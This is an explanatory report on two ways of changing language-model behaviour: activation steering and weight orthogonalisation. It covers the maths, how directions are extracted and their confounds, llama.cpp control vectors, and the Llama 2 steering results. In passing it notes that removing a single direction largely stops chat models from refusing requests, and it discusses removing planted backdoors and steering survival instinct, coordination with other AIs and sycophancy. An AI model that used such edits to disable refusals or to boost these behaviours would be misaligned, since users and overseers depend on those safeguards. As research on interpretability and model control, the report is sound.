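# Steering vectors and weight orthogonalisation: two ways to change a language model's behaviour, and what each costs in capability

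## Two separate choices: add or remove, at run time or in the weights

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and a chat assistant is a language model trained further to answer people. Developers usually change an assistant's behaviour by training it on more examples (fine-tuning) or by putting instructions in its prompt. Since about 2022, researchers have also worked on a more direct method. A model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text, and some of its behaviours seem to correspond to particular patterns in those lists. Someone who has found the pattern for a behaviour can strengthen or weaken that behaviour by changing the numbers, without a training run.

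There are two well-known ways to do this. Steering adds the pattern to the numbers the model computes as it runs. Weight orthogonalisation edits the model's weights, the stored numbers that training produced, so that the model can no longer generate the pattern. A typical target is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user regardless of the merits. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) presented a Meta chat model with the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. Adding a sycophancy pattern produced a reply that called this a great idea, while subtracting the same pattern produced one that declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat. A more serious target is a planted backdoor, where someone has trained a model to behave normally until a trigger, such as a certain phrase,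 appears in the input. A developer who removes the hidden behaviour also wants to keep the rest of the model intact, which is difficult because the numbers that carry an unwanted habit also carry everything else the model is doing.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks each token up in a table called the embedding matrix. What comes out is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, each token gets 1,600 of them. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small neural network, then works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it on:

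x̃ = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector it holds for one token at one layer is called an activation. The model turns the activation after the last layer into a probability for every possible next token.

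The residual stream does no processing of its own, and layers communicate only through it. What a layer writes there stays until a later layer cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few neurons and attention heads do this. A vector added at layer 13 is therefore still in the sum at layers 14 and 20, and a single addition can affect a whole answer. But if an engineer removes a pattern after layer 13, layer 14 may write it again.

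A layer's last step is to multiply an internal vector z by a matrix W, called an output matrix, and add the result Wz to the stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists all the matrices that write to the stream in a transformer: the embedding matrix, a matrix for token positions if the model has one, and the output matrix of every attention block and every MLP. Everything in the stream comes from one of these matrices, apart from bias terms, which are constant vectors that some layers add whatever the input. Weight orthogonalisation depends on this list being complete. The equations above leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the input each part reads from the stream. Including it complicates the algebra somewhat but doesn't change which matrices write to the stream.

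### Directions, and the arithmetic of projection

A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The same arithmetic works for a vector of 1,600 numbers, although nobody can picture the space it lies in. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in this space, and the concept is more strongly present the further an activation extends along that direction. If this is true of sycophancy, activations extend further along one particular direction when the model is about to flatter someone.

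The hypothesis does not hold for everything. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, point to the days of the week, which researchers have found arranged in a circle. Truthfulness seems to be a difficult case too. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the output of one attention head. A second classifier, restricted to directions perpendicular to the one the first relied on, still beat chance, and they concluded that truth occupies several dimensions. Removing one direction leaves part of such a concept behind. The hypothesis is best treated as an approximation that has worked for many behaviours but needs checking for each new one.

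Both methods need only a little arithmetic:

- The dot product of two vectors comes from multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results.
- A unit vector has length 1. The vector d = (0.6, 0.8) is one, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and it is a convenient way to record a direction without any particular strength.
- The dot product of an activation with a unit vector is the activation's component along that direction, that is, how far it extends that way. For the activation (5, 0) and the direction d it is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3.
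- The projection is the component times the unit vector, here 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). It is the part of the activation that lies along d.

Subtracting the projection from (5, 0) leaves (3.2, −2.4). Its dot product with d is 0, so it has no component along d.

### Add or remove

Activation addition adds the same vector to every activation x, giving x′ = x + s·v, where v is the steering vector and s is the steering strength. Directional ablation subtracts each activation's own projection onto a unit vector d, giving x′ = x − d(d·x). Suppose two activations have components 3 and −1 along d. Adding 2d to both moves the components to 5 and 1, which preserves the gap of 4 between them. Ablation moves both components to 0, lowering one by 3 and raising the other by 1, so it removes the gap and any information the model carried in it.

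This difference matters to someone who wants less of a behaviour, because either operation looks suitable. Subtracting 3d would bring the first activation to 0, as ablation does, but it would also move the second from −1 to −4. If d is a sycophancy direction, the second activation may well come from an answer that was not sycophantic. Subtraction would shift that activation as much as the sycophantic one, while ablation would barely change it. However, addition can increase or decrease the component by an adjustable amount, whereas ablation can only remove it. Glass and colleagues describe a softened version of ablation that removes a chosen fraction of the component, and a reversed version that enlarges it. Because the reversed version multiplies the existing component, it cannot produce a feature that was not already present, as they note.

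### At run time or in the weights

Either operation can be carried out at run time or in the weights. At run time, software changes the activations as the model computes them. The model's file stays the same, and an operator can switch the change on for one request and off for the next. Editing the weights changes the stored parameters once, and any ordinary software can then run the altered model.

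A direction can be added or removed either at run time or in the weights. For addition, Li and colleagues shift the outputs of selected attention heads in a "truthful" direction. However many heads they select, the shifts add up to one constant vector per layer. A bias term is also a constant vector, so they added the sum to the bias of each layer's attention output and released a Llama 2 model with the change built in. For removal, Arditi and colleagues replace every output matrix W with W − d dᵀW, which removes the component along d from each column. They show that this is equivalent to run-time directional ablation at every layer and every token.

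| | Change activations at run time | Change stored parameters |
|---|---|---|
| **Add a constant vector** | Activation addition: x′ = x + s·v | Addition stored as a bias term: b′ = b + s·v |
| **Remove the component along a direction** | Directional ablation: x′ = x − d(d·x) | Weight orthogonalisation: W′ = W − d dᵀW |

The top right cell is the least familiar of the four. A model can store a constant offset in its weights as a bias term, though Glass and colleagues appear to rule this out when they write that such an offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". They are correct if "weights" means matrices. A matrix's output depends on its input and is zero when the input is zero, so editing a matrix alone cannot guarantee a constant offset. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets this out in one formula. A linear step in a model computes Wh + b, where h is its input. A steering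 vector changes b, and the common forms of weight editing change W. If a model has no bias term at the right point, someone has to add one, which is a minor inconvenience.

The same formula shows how the two rows of the table differ. Weight orthogonalisation is a rank-one change to a matrix. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, observes that a rank-one change also pushes activations along one fixed direction, but by an amount that depends on the input. Addition pushes by the same amount every time, while removal subtracts however much the layer would have written along that direction.

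### Why "steering versus orthogonalisation" is a muddled comparison

People who ask whether steering or orthogonalisation is better are usually comparing adding a vector at run time (the top left cell of the table) with removing a direction from the weights (the bottom right cell). These methods differ in both the operation and where it is applied. If a steered model loses more points on a mathematics test than an orthogonalised one, the test alone cannot show whether adding is more harmful than removing or run-time changes are more harmful than stored ones.

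If directional ablation and weight orthogonalisation are equivalent, moving a removal from run time into the weights should leave the model's outputs unchanged, apart from rounding. The same applies to moving a constant vector into a bias term, provided the run-time version acted on every token. So the choice between run time and weights should matter very little by itself, but in practice it restricts which tokens and layers the change reaches. A bias acts on every token, including those of the user's question, whereas Panickssery and colleagues add their vector only at positions after the prompt. Arditi and colleagues add at a single layer and ablate at all of them. A comparison that changes both choices, such as run-time addition against removal in the weights, can therefore mix up the effects of the operation, the tokens and the number of layers. A fair test would vary one of these and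 hold the other two fixed.

Few studies have separated the two choices. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) did so in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers. They asked whether it is more effective to modify weights or activations, and which operation to use on activations, and answered "unclear" to both. Among the studies they surveyed, Chu et al. (2024) found projection more effective than addition, while Luo et al. (2024) found the opposite.

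### Where the names come from

Removal is the older idea. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied it to word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", computed the difference within each pair, and extracted the main direction the differences had in common. For words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they subtracted the projection onto this gender direction, rescaled the result to length 1, and stored the new vectors. This is nearly the method in the bottom right cell of the table, applied to a model with no layers. They credit Benjamin Schmidt with an independent and simpler version. They also found that the vectors for "male" and "female" both lay on the female side of zero, so a component of zero was not the midpoint between the two. Language models have the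 same problem, in that removing a direction from an activation does not necessarily make the behaviour neutral.

The term "steering vector" was in use by 2022, when Subramani and colleagues found each vector by a slow numerical search. In 2023 Turner, Thiergart and colleagues avoided the search in *Activation Addition* by running a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and using the difference between the activations. Panickssery and colleagues averaged this difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, and called the method contrastive activation addition. Glass and colleagues, among others, cite the Panickssery paper as Rimsky et al. (2024), so its method can be mistaken for two different ones.

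The term "representation engineering" comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023), which later papers cite as Zou et al. The paper already listed both addition and projection among the ways to control a model at run time. Wehner and colleagues prefer this term to "activation steering" as a name for the whole field because it can include methods that edit weights.

"Control vector" is mostly a practitioners' term. It spread with *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, an early 2024 post on vgel.me in which the programmer Theia Vogel introduced a software library called repeng. The post defines a control vector as a list of vectors, one per layer, and applies it by plain addition. The term has since appeared in academic work, including a 2025 conference paper on reasoning by Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich.

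Arditi and colleagues named weight orthogonalisation in 2024, when they found that removing a single direction largely stopped chat models from declining requests. Glass and colleagues have since extended the term "steering" to include this method. They call addition "offset steering" and removal "projection steering", and they describe steering as "embedded" when it is done by orthogonalising the weights. A paper with "steering" in its title may therefore be about any cell of the table.

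## Finding the direction from contrasting examples

Activation addition and weight orthogonalisation start from the same vector. Addition uses its direction and its length, while removal uses only its direction. Researchers usually find it in six steps:

1. Write a contrast set, that is, two groups of examples that differ, ideally, only in the behaviour of interest.
2. Run the model on every example.
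3. Record the activation at a chosen token position and at one or more layers.
4. Average the activations of each group, one layer at a time.
5. Subtract the average without the behaviour from the average with it.
6. Test the result on examples that played no part in making it.

The model only has to read the examples, so the procedure is cheap. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to make a vector. When the examples come in N pairs that share a prompt, the formula for layer L is:

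v_L = (1/N) Σᵢ [a_L(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a_L(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)]

Here pᵢ is the i-th prompt, cᵢ⁺ is an answer that shows the behaviour, cᵢ⁻ is an answer that shows its opposite, and a_L is the activation at layer L. The result is the mean-difference vector.

Suppose a model's activations each have three numbers. The average activation is (4, 2, 1) on sycophantic examples and (1, −2, 1) on non-sycophantic ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5 because 3² + 4² = 5². Dividing by 5 gives the unit direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The sycophantic average has a component of 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4 along d, and the non-sycophantic average has a component of 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −1. The third number averages 1 in both groups, so whatever it represents doesn't affect d. The midpoint between the two averages along d is 1.5, so an activation with no component along d is closer in that direction to the non-sycophantic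 average.

### Why the examples come in pairs

Panickssery and colleagues wrote each example as a multiple-choice question with two answers. In one question, the model is told that its developers would like it to use more slang and is asked whether it consents. Answer (A) is yes and answer (B) is no. The two examples in a pair differ only in their last token, the answer letter, and the activation is taken at that token. For sycophancy, they used two published sets of questions, one on language-processing research and one on politics, in which one answer matches the user's views.

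A model that has just read "(A" has to continue as an assistant that chose A. When Panickssery and colleagues let the model go on writing, it typically justified the chosen answer. When the letter marked a sycophantic answer, the model gave reasons for agreeing with the user even where it would normally disagree. The activation at that single letter therefore seems to hold information about the choice as well as the letter itself.

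We can treat each activation as a sum of three parts, which come from the question, the letter and the behaviour. The question part is the same on both sides of a pair, so subtraction removes it. The letter part remains, because one side ends in A and the other in B. It cancels across the whole set only if the sycophantic answer is (A) about as often as it is (B). Real activations don't split this neatly, so the cancellation is approximate.

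Braun (2025) points out in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that the average difference between paired examples equals the difference between the two groups' averages. Shuffling the pairs would therefore leave the vector unchanged. Pairing still helps because it guarantees that both groups contain the same questions, which is hard to achieve with two groups of unrelated texts.

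The contrasting examples can also be short sentences instead of multiple-choice questions. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects for each concept. For a planted backdoor, each pair should contain the same prompt, once with the trigger phrase and once with a harmless phrase of similar length. Without the harmless phrase, the difference between the prompts would mix the hidden behaviour with the presence of extra words. Writing these pairs requires knowing the trigger.

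### Which token and which layer

The choice of token changes the vector a good deal. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, average over every token of the prompt instead of taking one. Braun compared seven prompt formats for the same behaviours. Some ended in an answer letter or word, and others used an instruction or worked examples and stopped just before the answer. The cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Braun suggests that one reason for the differences is that choosing an answer takes different computations from producing whatever follows it. A model's "sycophancy direction" is therefore specific to one prompt format and one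 token position.

A rough visual test can help choose a layer. Panickssery and colleagues projected the activations into two dimensions and looked for clusters. The activations always separated by answer letter, but separation by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the model, often suddenly from one layer to the next. The test needs examples where the answer matching the behaviour is sometimes (A) and sometimes (B), since otherwise the two kinds of cluster would coincide.

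They then tried every layer on 50 held-out questions. Layer 13 of 32 and its neighbours had the largest effect in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and layer 14 or 15 usually did in the 13-billion version. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, also found that the effect rose towards the middle layers and declined after them. Of the four places they compared within a layer, the residual stream after the MLP adds its output tended to work best. Depth explains only part of the difference between layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a score for each layer that still correlated with the steering effect (r = 0.51) after controlling for the layer's position.

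The layer sweep has two weaknesses. Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiplier at every layer, although activations generally grow longer towards the end of a model, so a vector of a given length is smaller relative to the activations there. They also used the same 50 questions to choose the layer and to report the results, which tends to make the chosen layer look better than it is. It is safer to use separate examples for building the vector, choosing the layer and testing the final choice.

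A vector from one layer may still work at another. The layer-13 vectors also had an effect at other layers, and a larger one at some earlier layers, but the effect fell steeply around layer 17. This gives weak support to weight orthogonalisation, which usually removes one direction at every layer, but it also suggests that a direction from a middle layer may describe the behaviour poorly in later layers.

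### Other ways to get a direction

The simplest alternative is a single pair of prompts, such as the "Love" and "Hate" of Turner and colleagues. The resulting vector then also includes every other difference between the two prompts, and Panickssery and colleagues describe the method as inconsistent across behaviours and sensitive to wording. Braun's thesis indicates roughly how many pairs are enough. For most of 36 behaviours, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500, and a vector from 150 pairs had one above 0.95. The smaller sets were drawn from the same 500 pairs, which inflates these similarities somewhat.

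Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Applied to activations, it may pick out the subject of the text or something else that varies a lot but is unrelated to the behaviour. Applied to the differences within pairs, it finds the direction along which those differences vary most from pair to pair. Im and Li point out that in the ideal case, where every pair differs by exactly the same vector, there would be no variation for PCA to find. In their data on corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction), the contrasting groups of examples differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one PCA returned.

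A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell the two groups apart, and its weights give a direction. Im and Li found that the weight vector was close in direction to the mean difference but much shorter.

They compared these methods on seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, all at layer 13. The mean-difference vector gave the target answer the highest probability on every behaviour. Its average was 71%, compared with 56% for the probe and 53% for each version of PCA. The probe may have done worse partly because its vector was too short, since the largest multiplier they tried was 3. Length would not matter for weight orthogonalisation, which uses only the vector's direction. In free-form answers, the mean difference did best on four behaviours and the probe on three, including corrigibility by a wide margin. Xenos and colleagues tuned a version of PCA that uses several components. It did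 better than the mean difference on personality traits and emotions in Llama and Qwen models, but worse in a Gemma model. The mean difference is a good default, though other methods sometimes do better.

### The theoretical case for subtracting averages

Im and Li prove that adding the mean difference to the activations without the behaviour brings them closer to their partners with the behaviour, measured by average squared distance, than adding any other constant vector. This follows from the fact that an average minimises squared error, so it holds for any contrast set, including a bad one. The proof also covers only activations that start without the behaviour. When Im and Li added the vector on questions where the model already favoured the target answer, the probability of that answer fell by between 7 and 53 percentage points.

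Nora Belrose's argument, in a post for the research group EleutherAI, is more interesting because it allows the labels to be wrong. People who label examples "sycophantic" may have a slightly different concept in mind from the one the model uses. Suppose the model reads its own concept from an activation x by a linear formula, β·x + α, where nobody knows β. Belrose assumes only that this formula would predict the human labels better than a constant guess. The argument then has three steps:

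- Let δ be the mean difference. The dot product β·δ must be positive. If it were not, the formula would give the "sycophantic" examples an average score no higher than the others, and under the usual loss functions it could not beat a constant guess.
- Adding a unit vector u to an activation changes the model's reading by β·u. If u points even slightly away from δ, there is some β, consistent with the assumption, that makes this change negative. The intervention would then backfire.
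- Only the direction of δ itself rules this out for every such β. In the worst case, it is the safest direction to add.

The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, not its size, and it applies only if the model reads the concept linearly. A bigger problem is that the same argument applies to any other feature that predicts the labels. If most of the sycophantic examples are about politics, a linear "politics" feature also predicts the labels, and adding δ will increase that too.

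EleutherAI's researchers have a stronger result for removal. Neutralising the mean-difference direction is both necessary and sufficient to erase all linearly available information about a two-way concept. Once that direction is gone, the two groups have the same average, and no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. Another EleutherAI post extends the worst-case argument from addition to erasure. A trained probe's direction has no such property. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues found that a second truthfulness classifier still worked without the direction the first had used. The erasure result covers only linear information in the activations that were averaged, so a later layer may still recover the concept by other means.

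### Confounds

A confound is anything besides the behaviour that differs between the two groups. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives a case from image generation, where the "age" direction also changes gender if most of the old people in the examples are men.

In the three-number example, suppose that the third number records whether a text is about politics, and that most of the sycophantic examples are political. The average of the sycophantic examples might then be (4, 2, 6) instead of (4, 2, 1). The difference becomes (3, 4, 5), and the topic contributes 25 of its squared length of 50. Its cosine similarity with the topic direction, (0, 0, 1), is about 0.71.

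Xenos and colleagues deliberately introduced a confound of this kind. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic group. On the skewed data, the steering vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. Its AxBench score, which combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency, fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

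Those figures are for grand-mean centring, which subtracts the average of all the concept groups from the average of the target group. They do not apply to the ordinary two-group mean difference, although the same mechanism does. The low figure in the test, 0.071, is for the paper's own method, contrastive covariance steering, which finds directions along which the target group varies much more than the other groups do and keeps only the part of the vector that lies along them. It scored 0.543 on the skewed data. When the researchers used the topic labels and subtracted the vector's projection onto the topic direction, the score was 0.583. In the toy example, the same subtraction turns (3, 4, 5) back into (3, 4, 0). This subtraction can therefore remove a known confound. Contrastive covariance steering is for confounds that nobody has noticed, and it needs examples of other concepts, with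 5 to 10 of them providing most of the benefit.

When the contrasting examples are multiple-choice questions, a direction can capture the answer's letter instead of its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They extracted directions with A always meaning taboo, B normal and C expected, then froze the directions and reassigned the letters. If a direction had captured the meaning "expected", steering with it should have favoured whichever letter now meant "expected". Most of the steering effect was instead a preference for the original letter. With the original letters, steering moved the model's preference towards the target by 4.63 units of log-probability. Under the five other assignments, it still moved the preference by 3.00 to 4.13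 units towards the old letter, but by only −0.97 to 2.18 units towards the intended meaning.

Gao and colleagues used fixed answer letters, and balancing the letters would cancel much of this effect. The effect also appeared mainly in later layers, and their main test steered about three quarters of the way through each model. On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the directions followed the meaning more than the letter, perhaps partly because that test used middle layers. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a related fault in vectors that contrast a model's successes with its failures. If most of the failures have the same correct label, the vector mostly captures a preference for a label, and PCA has the same problem. The paper's suggested remedies include balancing the classes, swapping the labels in the prompts and projecting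 out the directions that produce the label words.

Besides reassigning the letters, a researcher can easily check for a confound by passing the vector through the model's output step and seeing which words score highest. Xenos and colleagues did this for a concept about handling dates in computer programs. The top words for the ordinary mean difference were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", which have no obvious connection with dates. Their own method returned fragments of date-handling code. The top words do not predict exactly what a steered model will write, but when they seem this unrelated to the concept, the researcher has good reason to recheck the examples.

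### Predicting whether a vector will work

A contrast set without obvious confounds can still produce an unreliable vector. Braun built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs for each, and tested them on 500 other prompts. Steering made the intended answer less likely on roughly a third of the test prompts, with a range of 3% to 50% across behaviours. Two properties of the recorded activations, both measurable before steering, predicted which behaviours would respond well to it.

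Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each pair's own difference and the overall vector, which is the average of those differences. The vector (3, 4, 0) could come from pairs that all differ by (3, 4, 0), which gives an agreement of 1. It could also come from a set in which half the pairs differ by (6, 0, 0) and half by (0, 8, 0). The vector then matches none of the pairs, and the agreement is 0.7. Differences that point in different directions also partly cancel, which makes their average shorter. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable ones.

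The other predictor is how well the two groups separate along the vector. Braun measures this with the discriminability index:

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2)

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the average components of the two groups along the vector, and s⁺ and s⁻ are their standard deviations. In the worked example, the averages are 4 and −1. If both standard deviations are 1, d′ is 5 and the groups hardly overlap. If both are 5, d′ is 1 and many sycophantic activations lie on the other group's side of the midpoint. Higher agreement and higher d′ were both associated with larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

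These measures are useful for comparing behaviours within one prompt format, but they can mislead across formats. Adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts raised directional agreement considerably, and with some formats ten pairs were enough to reproduce the full vector almost exactly for most behaviours. Yet no format steered clearly better than the others, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one were generally hard to steer with the rest. Pairs can agree because they all contain the same instruction, so agreement does not show that the model has one consistent direction for the behaviour. Braun concludes that some behaviours do not fit a single constant shift. For those behaviours, more pairs would make the average steadier but would not improve the fit.

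Some of the inconsistency may come from weak examples. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) argue that an ordinary average gives faint and clear examples of a concept equal weight, and that a few tokens can dominate the result. They instead weight each example by its estimated contribution to the model's representation of the concept. Their method outperformed unweighted versions at reducing toxicity, introducing chosen objects and increasing truthfulness. However, it changes activations with a more flexible formula than adding one vector, so weighting the examples might not improve a plain mean difference in the same way.

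### Both methods inherit the errors

Neither addition nor removal can correct a bad direction. Adding the contaminated vector (3, 4, 5) once moves an activation 5 units along the true sycophancy direction and also 5 units towards politics. If an activation has a component of 4 along the sycophancy direction and none along the topic direction, removing the contaminated direction leaves components of 2 and −2. Half of the sycophancy remains, and the model now has a false signal that the text is not about politics. If the edit is in the weights, every later user gets this error on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to sycophancy.

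## Adding the vector while the model runs

Activation addition is a single sum, which papers usually write as

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation and α is the steering strength, written as x and s in the earlier formula. A negative α subtracts the vector. To produce each token of an answer, software runs the model up to the chosen layer, adds αv to the activation there, and runs the remaining layers on the result.

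In the three-number example, the steering vector was (3, 4, 0). The average sycophantic activation, (4, 2, 1), had a component of 4 along the sycophancy direction, and the average non-sycophantic one, (1, −2, 1), had a component of −1. Setting α to −1 to reduce sycophancy changes the average sycophantic activation to (1, −2, 1), which is the non-sycophantic average and an ordinary value for the model.

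The same subtraction also applies to activations already at (1, −2, 1). If one answer in ten is sycophantic, it shifts the other nine as well. It turns these activations into (−2, −6, 1), with a component of −6. If the standard deviation along this direction is 1, that is five standard deviations below the non-sycophantic average. The later layers have rarely received such an input, so their output is hard to predict. This is the main reason constant addition can damage answers that needed no change.

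### Layer, tokens and strength

An engineer can also add vectors at several layers. The example code in the vgel.me post does so at 13 layers of Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each addition stays in the residual stream, so the additions accumulate. If the 13 vectors point roughly the same way and no layer cancels them, their total is about 13 times as large as a single addition, so a strength of 1 is not comparable between single-layer and 13-layer steering.

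Researchers also differ in which tokens they change. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while Turner and colleagues add theirs at the start of the prompt. Aparin and Gaintseva change every position during generation in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026). Each new token is then steered directly and also attends to earlier tokens that were steered, so the effect can build up over a long answer. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that steering every position limits how strongly one can steer before the text gets worse, and they suggest trying a smaller, better-chosen set of tokens.

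How far steering moves an activation depends on both the strength and the length of the vector it multiplies. A strength of 1 moves an activation by 5 units with v = (3, 4, 0), but the same move takes a strength of 5 with the unit vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). Panickssery and colleagues rescaled the vectors for their different behaviours to a common length, so a multiplier of 1 gives every behaviour an equally large push, though its size may differ from the original gap between the two groups. Because vector lengths vary, strengths from different papers are rarely comparable.

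The length of the activation matters as well. A push of 5 units is half the length of an activation of length 10, but only a twentieth of one of length 100. One remedy is to set the strength separately for each token, as a fixed fraction k of the activation's length:

h′ = h + k‖h‖d

Here d is the unit direction and ‖h‖ is the length of h. Every token's activation therefore gets the same push relative to its length. The nine in ten answers that needed no push still get one, which moves activations already on the non-sycophantic side further in that direction.

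### When a bias term can do the same job

An engineer can build activation addition into the model by replacing the bias b at the end of a layer's MLP with b + αv. This adds αv to the residual stream after that layer at every token, with no extra step at run time. Adding vectors at several layers means changing one bias in each.

This works only if the vector and the strength are the same for every token and every request. A bias therefore cannot apply only after the prompt, and its strength cannot depend on the activation's length. Some models normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream, which would rescale a bias placed inside the layer. In those models the bias has to be added after the normalisation.

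The published Llama 2 experiments with contrastive activation addition did not add the vector at the prompt tokens, so they don't quite match early descriptions of the method as a change to one bias term with no extra computation at run time. A vector stored as a bias would also change how the model processes the question, and its effects would need a separate test. Using a bias saves very little computation, because adding a few thousand numbers takes almost no time next to the billions of multiplications that a 7-billion-parameter model performs for each token. The practical advantage of a bias is that the change is saved in the model's own file.

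### Control-vector files

Many practitioners keep the vector in a separate file instead. The short program in the vgel.me post adds each layer's entry to the activation just before running that layer. The documentation for Theia Vogel's library, *repeng* (vgel, 2024), explains how to export a vector to GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers. The exported vector can be used with any quantised copy of the model, one that stores its weights at lower precision to save memory.

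According to the source code in *llama adapter.cpp*, the file supplies one vector for each layer except layer 0, and each vector contains as many 32-bit numbers as an activation does. For a model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, the file is about half a megabyte, while the model itself takes up several gigabytes. The program rejects vectors of the wrong length, but that check alone would not catch a vector made for a different model with activations of the same length, and its direction would probably mean nothing in the model being run.

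llama.cpp adds each layer's vector to the activations of all the tokens it is processing, so its operation is closer to a bias than to the after-the-prompt method of Panickssery and colleagues. The manual page from Debian lists options for loading several control vectors, scaling each one and restricting them to a range of layers. To make a file, users can run llama.cpp's *cvector-generator*, which applies PCA unless they ask for the mean. Its worked example uses a strength of 0.8 on layers 10 to 31, with the advice that control vectors work better above layer 10. Given how the mean difference compared with PCA in Im and Li's tests, the mean seems the better setting to try first.

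Some software makes it hard to switch a vector on and off between requests. In a December 2024 feature request, copied on Good First Issue, a user complained that every change to a vector's strength meant restarting llama.cpp's server and reloading the model. *Package {llamaR}*, an R interface, takes a vector's values directly and applies them to an open session. Support has also varied by model. Release b8416 of llama.cpp added support for control vectors to Qwen3.5 and other models that had lacked it.

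### The Llama 2 experiments

The best-known behavioural results for activation addition come from Panickssery and colleagues, who tested the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. These models are now old and weak, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They studied seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. For each behaviour, they measured the probability that the model gave to the matching answer, averaged over 50 held-out questions. The following scores are for six of the behaviours in the 13B model, with the vector added at layer 13.

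| Behaviour | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Adding the vector raised the first five behaviours by 17 to 28 percentage points, while subtracting it lowered them by only 2 to 12 points. Both adding and subtracting the vector lowered sycophancy slightly. The choice of layer may have contributed, since layer 14 or 15 usually worked better in the 13B model. The dessert example at the start of this report came from the 7B model with multipliers of 2 and −2.

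The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate the 7B model's free-form answers for sycophancy. The average rating was 0.58 without steering, 1.26 with the vector added and 0.26 with it subtracted. Steering moved the ratings in the right direction, but the scale was supposed to run from 1 to 10, and even the unsteered average is below 1. With so little sycophancy to remove, the questions were apparently too easy to show how well subtraction would work on a seriously sycophantic model.

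GPT-4 and human readers both judged the text to be worse at larger multipliers, so Panickssery and colleagues limited the range they used. Their finding that steering had little effect on a general knowledge test therefore applies only to moderate multipliers.

### The dispute over fine-tuning

Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B model on the multiple-choice questions they had used to make the vectors. The fine-tuned models scored above 90% on most of the held-out multiple-choice tests. Whether the training carried over to free-form answers depended on the behaviour, as these GPT-4 ratings show:

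| Intervention on the 7B model | Corrigibility | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.82 | 0.58 |
| Vector added | 4.70 | 1.26 |
| Fine-tuned towards the behaviour | 6.49 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned towards it, vector added | 7.28 | 0.00 |
| Vector subtracted | 2.30 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned against the behaviour | 1.60 | 0.58 |
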